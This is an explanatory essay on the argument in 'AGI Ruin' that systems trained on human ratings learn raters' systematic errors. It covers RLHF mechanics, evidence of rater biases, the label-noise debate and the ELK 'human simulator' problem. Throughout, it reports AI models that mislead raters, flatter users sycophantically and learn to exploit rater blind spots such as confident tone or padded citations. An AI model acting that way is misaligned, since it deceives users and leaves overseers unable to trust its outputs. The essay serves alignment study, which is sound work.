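# Learning raters' systematic errors from human feedback

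## The claim and the training method it concerns

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on people's judgments. Raters say which of a system's outputs they prefer, and developers adjust the system to produce more of what the raters liked. Some of the raters' mistakes are predictable. According to one argument in AI safety, a system that learns perfectly from human ratings learns those predictable mistakes too, and a very capable system that did everything it could to get high ratings would kill the people who give them.

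Suppose raters compare answers to factual questions and have no time to open the sources. Many will take a long list of citations as a sign of careful work, so an answer with twelve references tends to beat one with three, even if nine of the twelve are irrelevant. Training on those votes rewards the model for adding references, even irrelevant ones.

Real votes look somewhat like this. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and picked the better reply. Replies with more citations did better. In a subsample of roughly 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), and irrelevant ones almost as strongly (0.273). These correlations don't prove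 that the citations won the votes. Other raters behave differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by researchers who had access to the cited sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. The two groups differ in expertise and in the questions they judged, so the contrast can't be attributed to source access alone, but it suggests that the preference for citations depends on the raters and the conditions.

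### Item 20 of "A List of Lethalities"

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in five sentences of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay he posted on the online forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay gives more than forty numbered reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone if development stays on its current path. Yudkowsky means "kill" literally, and in the edition that MIRI later published with a new preamble, he counts any outcome with survivors as success. The argument about raters is item 20, in a group (items 16 to 24) on the central difficulties of "outer and inner alignment", two terms explained below.

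*AGI Ruin* argues in item 20 that the people involved are fallible and, in particular, that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that faithfully learns from their feedback therefore learns "an unfaithful description of human preferences". The operators die, it claims, if a system can "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators". The "referent" is whatever the ratings actually track, rather than what the developers hoped they would track. Yudkowsky adds that this is a fact about the territory, not the map. In other words, the errors are in the raters, who are part of the world the system is learning about, so a more accurate learner reproduces those errors more accurately.

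Items 18 and 19 are easy to confuse with item 20. Item 18 is about a reward signal that an AI can seize or fake by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who issue it. Item 20 applies even when nobody has interfered with the raters, because they still get some things wrong. According to item 19, nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than shallow functions of those rewards and inputs.

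### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

Item 20 refers to "human feedback" in general. The main technique that fits this description is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. RLHF has three parts: collecting feedback, fitting a model of the feedback, and training the AI against that model.

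Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers written by people. They sample two or more responses to each prompt, and raters compare them, since picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real comparison as its running example. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, because political positions change. The rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The data set records the preference but not the reason, so this one entry doesn't show whether the rater chose that answer for its correct name, its greater length or its cautious tone.

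Next, the developers fit a reward model, typically a copy of a language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. Call that number r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

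Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the model means choosing the r that makes the observed votes most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them.

The calculation never takes into account whether a rater was right. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, and fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. Suppose the only features are accuracy and number of citations. If the raters tend to prefer answers with more citations even at equal accuracy, the best-fitting weight on citations is positive. More votes from the same raters make the estimate of that weight more precise but don't move it towards zero.

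Finally, the developers train the language model itself, which at this stage they call the policy: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. They look for the policy π that makes the following as large as possible, on average over prompts:

expected r − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. τ sets the penalty per unit of movement. Developers include this penalty because they don't fully trust r. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model while its answers get no better. Developers often repeat the whole cycle several times with fresh outputs and comparisons.

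Direct preference optimisation is a variant that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. It uses the same data, so the raters' leanings still enter. Another variant trains on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. An automatic check replaces the rater in this case, so item 20 does not directly apply.

### True, human and training reward

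*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward, R*, is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward, R-human, is what raters approve, usually working alone and under time pressure. The training reward, R-train, is the score the policy trains on, which in RLHF is normally the output of the reward model. Raters judge correctness imperfectly, so a reward model trained to imitate them inherits their errors and adds some of its own.

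The two gaps call for different remedies. The gap between training reward and human reward comes from ordinary modelling error. The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and may give a high score to something that every rater would reject. Similarly, an early summarisation system trained on an even cruder score, ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, produced summaries that people could barely read. More comparisons or a better reward model can narrow this gap. The gap between human reward and true reward comes from the raters' own error, as with the irrelevant citations. Item 20 is about this second gap. A reward model that predicted every rating exactly would close the first gap but leave the second unchanged.

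Wen and colleagues roughly measured the difference while preparing an experiment on programming. In a pilot study, their evaluators often judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers then scored programs by a rule that imitates this habit, passing any program that gets through the two simplest tests available. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, while actual correctness, meaning that the program passed every test in the benchmark, correlated with them at only 0.49. Two evaluators judging the same program agreed at 0.63, so the rule came close to the highest correlation one could expect. The evaluators were students and the task was narrow, but modeling their shortcut would have predicted these ratings better than checking whether the code worked.

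A policy that exploits the gap between human and true reward also does more harm than one that exploits only the reward model. When only the reward model overrates a bad output, a person who sees it can reject it, but that safeguard fails if the output misleads people too. Misleading people is also harder to learn, because the policy is trained only on a proxy for the human reward. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey of problems with RLHF. They class mistakes from lack of time or attention as tractable within RLHF. They class the fact that people can be misled, which lets a system game their evaluations, as a fundamental limitation that developers could fully overcome only with a technique that is no longer RLHF.

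Writing the true reward as R* makes it look more certain than it is. Wen and colleagues note that establishing it usually takes several experts working without a time limit, and their judgments, though better, are still human judgments. For tasks too hard for the best experts, nobody can compute R* at all.

### Why this is a failure of outer alignment

The heading above item 20 uses a distinction from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match the goal the developers have in mind. Training may also produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Inner alignment is the problem of making that goal match the training objective. The two may differ even though pursuing the system's goal led to good scores during training.

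Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner failure with a maze. Developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which during training, but the difference shows in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. The example becomes an outer failure if a person hands out the rewards and regularly mistakes doors painted on the wall for real ones. An agent that learns exactly what earns the reward will then walk up to painted doors, because the reward itself is wrong.

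In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky grants, for the sake of argument, that the system learns the ratings perfectly and pursues precisely what it learned, and argues that the result is lethal anyway. This assumption is generous by the essay's standards, because in item 16 he denies that training hard on an exact objective makes a system pursue that objective in new situations. If both items are right, solving inner alignment would leave the raters' errors in place, and correcting the raters would not settle what the system ends up pursuing. Evidence that a trained system does not pursue ratings, whether the result is good or bad, does not refute item 20, because item 20 only covers systems that do.

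### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky runs the steps together. Taken apart, they are these:

1. Raters err systematically. Some of their mistakes recur in the same direction on kinds of case that one can describe.
2. The best predictor of ratings predicts those mistakes, so a good enough learner picks them up.
3. Optimising for ratings favours the cases that produce errors, because those are the cases where a high rating is available without the quality it is supposed to reflect.
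4. At high capability, whatever gets the highest possible rating is lethal.

A reader can accept the earlier premises without accepting the last. Something like this happened in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which collects item-by-item responses to the essay from eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the remaining errors. Another accepted the statement but was unsure whether developers could build in enough self-correction where human feedback matters most. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the eight worked from a one-line summary that contained only the first premise.

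The last premise depends on strong optimisation of ratings, which developers deliberately limit in RLHF by using a KL penalty. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue between the researchers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Wentworth points out that item 20 alone is compatible with a world in which someone trains an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, asks for more of the happy ones, and gets what they wanted. Item 20 covers only an AI that optimises hard for the labels. Wentworth expects training to produce such an AI, because pursuing the ratings earns more reward wherever they diverge from the intended goal, but item 20 doesn't include that claim.

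In the same exchange, Tyre also asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic and not just somewhat wasteful. Wentworth answers that a model that was only slightly off everywhere would be fine, but he thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in some regions, and that a powerful optimiser can reach regions no rater had in mind. Much of the disagreement over item 20 is about whether he is right.

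Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model mathematically how the effects of pursuing a fixed objective depend on an agent's capability. The objective scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them, and they count a reward model fitted to human choices as one such objective. Under their conditions, an agent that acts at random or in simple ways is safe, because bringing about an extreme outcome takes competence. An agent of limited capability produces outcomes of real value. A sufficiently capable agent maximising the same objective causes a catastrophe, unless the designers have conveyed an impractically large amount of information about what they want. On this model, high scores and satisfied users at one level of capability are poor evidence about what the same ratings would lead to at a much higher level.

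## Systematic errors and random errors in human ratings

The first premise of item 20 is that some of raters' errors are systematic. This matters because collecting more votes cancels out random errors but not systematic ones.

### Two votes of 70 to 30

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about a drug dose, one correct and one wrong. All of them can tell which is which, but the interface is clumsy and 30 click on the wrong answer by accident. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model that best fits this 70-to-30 vote scores the correct answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

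Now suppose the interface works, but the wrong answer sounds confident while the correct one is hedged, and 70 of the 100 raters prefer the wrong answer because they mistake its tone for knowledge. The gap is again 0.85, but it now favours the wrong dose.

Extra votes make both estimates more precise. With 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval around a gap of 0.85 runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000 votes, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89. This makes developers more certain of something true if the errors are slips of the finger, but of something false if they come from the confident tone. Likewise, developers who go with the majority of eleven raters will get the right dose 92% of the time with the first kind of error and 8% of the time with the second.

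Random errors also preserve the ranking of answers. If every vote has the same chance ε of flipping, an answer that would have won a share p of the votes wins ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With ε at 30%, a 90% share shrinks to 66% and a 60% share to 54%, but both answers still win. The ranking reverses only if more than half of all votes flip.

Some versions of the reward model account for random error explicitly by multiplying the difference in scores by a "rationality parameter" β, so that the probability of preferring A to B is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A small β represents careless raters and pulls every predicted probability towards 50%, but never past it. If 70% of raters choose the wrong dose, the fitted model therefore has to score the wrong dose higher than the right one, whatever positive value β takes. Developers usually treat β as a constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*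 (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to assuming that raters deviate from their real preferences only through uniform random noise.

The usual quality checks don't distinguish systematic errors from random ones either. Two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) whether 70% of raters choose the right answer or the wrong one. Average accuracy is only a little more helpful. Suppose raters pick the correct answer 70% of the time on ordinary questions, but 30% of the time on the one question in ten where the wrong answer sounds more confident. Their overall accuracy is 66%, which looks like slightly more random error. To find the systematic error, a developer needs answers whose correctness is known independently, and has to group the votes by type of question.

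### Errors that raters share

A mistake survives averaging only if many raters make it or a few make it consistently. Working conditions can produce such mistakes. Companies often pay raters per example, which encourages raters to cut corners, as Casper and colleagues note, and people under the same pressure tend to take the same shortcuts. Instructions can also produce shared mistakes. Raters who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive or empty answers, because answers with little content violate few constraints.

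Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a less familiar source of shared error, the rater's condition while rating, such as strain after hours of distressing material. They let the score depend on the rater's state s, so the probability that the rater prefers one answer also depends on s. The reward model then learns from the average of these probabilities over the states the raters happened to be in.

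Suppose rested raters prefer an accurate answer to a soothing one 70% of the time, and exhausted raters only 20% of the time. If 40% of the votes come from exhausted raters, the accurate answer wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50% of the votes, and the reward model scores the two answers equally even though no rater was indifferent between them.

Under this model, the effects of rater state average out if they are independent across raters and over time and centred on a stable preference. If some state is persistently common and pushes judgments one way, its effect remains in the average, even when raters' states are independent of each other. Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it reduces the effective number of independent votes. By the standard formula, n votes with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so a thousand votes with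 an average correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to about twenty independent ones.

So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not test whether raters' state affects their preference votes, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people who rank chatbot answers. Existing data sets would not settle the question, because they rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day.

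### Mistakes raters would acknowledge

The evidence for other errors is better. To tell whether a vote was a mistake or just a preference someone else doesn't share, a useful test is whether the rater would change it after seeing what they had missed.

Overlooked defects pass this test easily. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people evaluating machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also cite a study by Perry and colleagues (2022) in which people failed to notice security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced. People who ask for a secure program don't want one with security holes. The student evaluators in Wen and colleagues' pilot made the same sort of mistake when they judged programs by two or three simple tests.

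Errors of reasoning can be just as regular. Horter and colleagues use the best-known example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and say which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model trained on such votes would learn to prefer the answer with more fitting detail. Horter and colleagues did train models on votes of this kind, but they simulated the raters, with three biased votes for every correct one, so their experiments don't show how often real raters fall for it. (Their aim was to give suspect votes less weight.)

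The example of the confident wrong dose has a real counterpart too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in a more or less assertive style and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive answers. This is more telling than a preference for confident prose, because they were looking specifically for factual errors rather than giving an overall opinion. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo also found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy.

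### Agreement, length and taste

Raters also like answers that agree with them. The standard evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which analysed about 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had collected for training. A language model labelled each pair of answers for features such as truthfulness, tone and agreement with the user's stated views. Agreement was among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. In a separate test on common misconceptions, people sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception over one that corrected it.

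Whether a preference for agreement is an error depends on the question. If a user believes that a vaccine causes a disease it doesn't cause, and rates an answer highly for confirming that belief, the rating is an error because the user is wrong about what they asked. But if a user dislikes modern architecture and prefers a travel guide that leaves it out, the preference isn't an error. The first analysis pooled both kinds of case, so it shows that agreeing with raters wins votes, but it doesn't show what share of those votes the raters would take back.

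A preference for longer answers can also be reasonable, since some readers want detail and a longer answer may contain more of what they asked for. The preference becomes an error when raters take length as a sign of thoroughness and the extra text is padding. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal et al., 2023) found that training language models on a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Language models standing in for human raters judged that improvement, so this is only indirect evidence about people. The two studies of citations described earlier suggest the same caution, since their raters differed over whether more references made an answer better.

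Other differences between raters are not mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research in which people's beliefs and identities affected which remarks they labelled as toxic, and some of those researchers argue for keeping such disagreement in the data instead of treating it as noise. The choice of raters therefore matters. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about half of the raters for one of its early systems were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and that it had selected raters partly for agreement with its own researchers. A model trained on these raters' votes learns their tastes, which may be unfair to everyone else and falls short of what the developers wanted if they meant to serve everyone. A different or larger group of raters would change that result, but no choice of ordinary raters would remove an error that nearly everyone makes.

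### Ratings of sycophantic and disempowering answers

More recent work has studied what happens to people after they receive an answer they like, which helps show whether the rating was a mistake.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the human advisers did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The paper also reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

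A high rating is accurate if the participant wanted comfort, but mistaken if they wanted to know whether they had behaved badly, because the advice on that was poor. The rating doesn't show which of these the participant wanted, and "quality" is an odd word for comfort. The experiments don't establish who was right in each real conflict, so we can't tell from them how many of the ratings were errors. They do show that people can rate advice highly even when it makes a quarrel harder to mend.

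Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with these risks more favourably than ordinary ones.

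When there were signs that users had actually acted on the chatbot's judgment in place of their own, for instance by sending a message it had written and then regretting it, ratings fell below the usual level. These users met the test above, since they saw what they had missed and judged the conversation differently. When there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, however, ratings stayed high, presumably because the users had not found out that the beliefs were false and so could not report the error. Only some users leave ratings, so these figures may not hold for the rest. But ratings of this kind are used in training, and OpenAI named users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one contributor to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

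The evidence for the first premise is good overall. The errors recur, and several are simple enough to describe in a sentence. For example, raters overlook defects that take work to find, and they find fewer factual errors in assertive prose. There is weaker evidence that preferring agreement or length is an error, because mistakes are mixed with legitimate wishes in those preferences.

### The objection from label noise

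Neural networks can learn from data in which most of the labels are wrong. In Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist, Simplicia, asks why biased ratings wouldn't then just make a model slightly worse, instead of leading to death. She finds it plausible as philosophy that errors in ratings would favour gaming the ratings over doing what people want, but she can't reconcile this with the experiments on noisy labels.

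In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on standard image collections, keeping one correct label for each image and adding many copies of the images with random labels. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognised 91% of the digits.

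The network can learn from mostly wrong labels because the right label is still the most common one. A random label is right one time in ten, so if a picture of a 3 gets 100 random labels and one correct one, on average 11 of the 101 labels are "3" and each of the other nine digits gets 10. The wrong labels are spread evenly and roughly cancel out, and with enough examples the network can detect the small excess of right ones. This takes a lot of data. With 10 random labels per correct one, the network needed 2,000 correctly labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 10,000.

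Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors with a pattern, which is closer to item 20. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and skewed them, so that pictures of a given digit received one particular wrong label more often than the others. They increased the skew in steps until that wrong label was as common as the right one. Accuracy hardly changed until the two were almost equally common.

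The alignment researcher Alex Turner and John Wentworth argued about this result in the discussion of Davis's dialogue. Turner took it as evidence against item 20. He reasoned that mislabelling a digit the same way much but not most of the time is surely a regular and compactly describable error. If such errors were as dangerous as item 20 suggests, the network should have done worse as they became more frequent, and it didn't. Turner still expects bad labels to make some things go meaningfully wrong, but denies that they are an obvious lethality.

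Wentworth replied that the experimenters had always kept the right label at least as common as any wrong one. Item 20 is about cases in which the label people most often give is wrong, and he argued that a network would learn the wrong label in those cases. He read the published graph as showing that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the right label and a wrong one were equally common. That is what one would expect of a network that learns how often each label occurs and outputs the most frequent. If 20% of the 1s are labeled "7", it gives "7" a probability of about 20% and still outputs "1". At a tie, it picks between the two at random. Once "7" is more common, it should output "7" nearly every time, though the experiment stopped before that point. Wentworth added that an experiment this remote from the question shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

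Turner answered that this doesn't confirm item 20 either. A network's outputs mean only what the labels make them mean, so it isn't surprising that a network outputs "7" when most labels were "7". Another reply was that Wentworth's account predicts that accuracy stays flat up to the tie, whereas in some of the experiments it fell steadily as the researchers added random labels. The need for more data probably explains this fall. Those experiments held the number of correct labels fixed, and Rolnick and colleagues found that with enough data, networks reached similar accuracy at every level of noise.

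Wentworth is right that the experiment includes no case in which the wrong label is the most common one, so it can't show that networks tolerate such cases. Turner's point still holds in the narrower sense that systematic errors do little damage to a classifier unless the wrong answer also becomes the most common one.

The objection is weaker for reward models than either of them allowed. A digit classifier reports only its top choice, so a bias too small to change that choice doesn't appear in the output, but a reward model also outputs the size of the difference. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a plainly worded wrong one 90% of the time, a score gap of 2.20, and prefer the same correct answer to a confidently worded wrong one 70% of the time, a score gap of 0.85. The majority is right in both comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them still learns to reward unwarranted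 confidence. It scores the confident wrong answer 1.35 higher than the plain one and predicts that raters would choose it 79% of the time if they compared the two directly.

Majorities are also sometimes wrong. If evaluators miss more than half of the critical errors in a summary, as they did in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, then most of them will overlook a typical critical error and vote on the basis of something other than accuracy. The noise in the MNIST experiments was also simpler than raters' errors, because it depended only on which digit a picture showed. Raters' errors depend on details of the answer, such as its tone, which a model can change without correcting the content.

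## Whether a model learns the raters' judgments or what the raters were judging

The second premise holds by definition for the best possible predictor of ratings, but training may not produce that predictor. A model might instead learn what the raters were trying to judge, such as whether an answer is correct, and treat the ratings that don't fit as noise.

Most raters might share a false belief, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains. A language model trained on medical textbooks has the information that this is a myth. If the raters reward the myth, the rule "give the correct answer" fits their votes on other questions but not on this one, while "give the answer raters believe" fits all of them. During training, the two rules give different answers only where raters are wrong. They would differ more often on harder questions later, because raters would get more of those wrong.

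### Two kinds of generalisation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this distinction in his 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization". His example is a system that learns to label videos from labels people supplied. It might learn to predict what label a person would give. Or it might connect the word "apple" with the contents of a video in roughly the way a person's brain does, and so use the same concept of an apple.

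Both systems give the same labels on ordinary videos. They can differ on a video that contains only a line of text offering the viewer $100 to label it an apple. If people would take the money, an accurate label predictor outputs "apple", but the system that uses the concept doesn't, because the video contains no apple. Such a video is unlikely to appear in a training set by chance, but a powerful search for the video with the highest apple score would find it, or find one that gets people to answer "apple" even more reliably.

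The bribe stands in for less obvious loopholes. In the discussion of Davis's dialogue, John Wentworth pointed out that offering raters money is a poor way for a chatbot to get high ratings, because they know it can't pay, and that tricking them works better.

Christiano expected the result to depend on the kind of simplicity the learning method favours. A search for the shortest program that fits the labels would tend to find a label predictor, while a search for the smallest circuit would tend to find the concept. One reason is that a short program can run long enough to simulate a person, whereas a circuit needs a separate component for every step. Neural networks are more like circuits in this respect, which is mildly encouraging, though training doesn't find the smallest network that fits the data.

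### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano later developed the distinction at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera recording and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera.

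To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap somehow. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. They train it on simple cases that people can label with confidence and hope it also answers correctly in cases people can't judge.

The reporter they want is a direct translator, which reads the answer off the predictor's own representation. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. After an undetectable swap, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

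The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions, uses two worlds to separate a human simulator from a direct translator. The diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other, but a hacked camera makes them look identical. A human simulator answers as a person would, so it has to give the same answers in both worlds, while a direct translator can give different ones.

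### How errors in the labels favour the simulator

People produce the labels, so simulating people is in a sense the correct way to reproduce the labels. Christiano and colleagues observe that if the labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake and the direct translator doesn't. The discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* makes the same point about predictable errors, but adds that a correct answer can have many wordings, and even an honest system needs a fairly good model of how people think to choose the one a person would choose. So a system may need a model of the rater just to word its answers, and could then use that model to predict the rater's mistakes.

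A model can have the right concept and still learn the raters' judgments instead. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth asks whether an AI trained on examples of happiness would develop something like the human concept of happiness, and whether its planning would aim at that concept. He guesses yes to the first and no to the second. Knowing how to manipulate ratings is also separate from trying to do it. Davis reported that GPT-4, when asked how an AI could get good ratings, listed incentives for mislabelling seventh among eight ideas, but this doesn't show that the model was trying to bribe anyone. A capable language model probably represents both the truth and what raters believe, and the question is which of them training connects to its outputs.

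A rough calculation shows how this might depend on the amount of data. The length of an explanation can be measured in bits, as the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the actual votes from it. If 10% of votes are predictable mistakes, a rule that predicts only the truth has to treat them as random, and the corrections take about 0.47 bits per vote. A perfect model of the raters needs no corrections. If it takes 10,000 more bits to state than the rule about truth, it becomes the shorter explanation after about 21,000 votes. If only 1% of votes are mistakes, that takes about 124,000 votes. The figure of 10,000 bits is invented, and neural networks don't literally minimise this sum, but the calculation shows why a learner with little data could learn the truth while one with enough data could learn the raters' judgments. The votes alone don't show which of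 them are mistakes, because behaviour alone doesn't separate a person's preferences from their errors.

### Simplicity, pretraining and early stopping

There are three main reasons to hope that training produces the direct translator anyway.

The direct translator may be simpler, because it only needs to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, while a human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything they see. Christiano and colleagues take this argument seriously but construct a counterexample. As the predictor's model of the world grows more detailed, the translation can become more complicated, while the model of the human stays the same size.

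They work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move, collide and decay. To recognise an object, the translator has to contain its whole pattern of cells, so an object with ten times as many cells needs a description about ten times as long. The description of the rules people use to reason about objects grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a simulation of the people has a shorter description than the translator.

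Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computation time was more promising than penalising length, because a direct translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already done. It still fails in their worst case, where human reasoning takes little computation to simulate and the predictor's model is enormous. They were looking for a method that never fails and rejected any with one conceivable failure, so their counterexamples show that a preference for simplicity can fail to produce the direct translator, but not that the simulator is usually simpler.

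Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text before anyone rates its answers, is another reason for hope. Davis argued, in the voice of the dialogue's optimist, that language models get most of their abilities from this stage and that feedback only adjusts them. If a model already has a good concept of a correct answer, a few ratings may be enough to select it. Wentworth replied that pretraining on the internet also teaches a model how people think, and so makes the raters' errors easier to predict. In the calculation above, if pretraining has supplied most of the model of the raters and the rest takes 500 bits to specify instead of 10,000, the model of the raters becomes the shorter explanation after only about 1,100 votes. Pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to specify both rules, and it's not obvious which benefits more.

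The last reason is that developers can stop training early. A model may learn the broad pattern in the votes before it learns the exceptions, so stopping at the right moment would prevent it from learning the exceptions. But developers need to recognise that moment, and stopping early also limits how much the model learns about the task.

Eli Tyre raised a related doubt about Wentworth's argument. Early in training, an AI doesn't yet have a detailed model of the rating process, so simple lessons such as "don't hurt people" may be learned first and persist. Tyre recognised that this requires the right amount of generalisation. The AI has to get from "stabbing people with this knife is bad" to "harming people is bad", or it will treat a knife with a different handle as a new case, but it must not generalise so far that it infers the rating process behind all its examples. Wentworth answered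 that the more general an AI's intelligence is, the more its behaviour comes from explicit models and planning, and the less from early habits. He called this a very rough claim, and Tyre remained unsure, partly because GPT-4 seemed fairly general and might still be mostly a collection of heuristics.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

These arguments don't settle which kind of generalisation real networks show. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposed experiments to find out. Its discussion suggests that good generalisation is more plausible for some kinds of report, such as putting a model's internal representations into words, than for decisions. Such experiments are hard in practice because researchers need labels better than the raters' own to tell whether a model is more accurate than its raters.

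Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this by replacing the human rater with a small AI model. They worked at OpenAI and ran each test in three steps. They trained a small model on correct labels and used its imperfect predictions on new examples as "weak labels". They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

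PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older network that was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, so it recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%.

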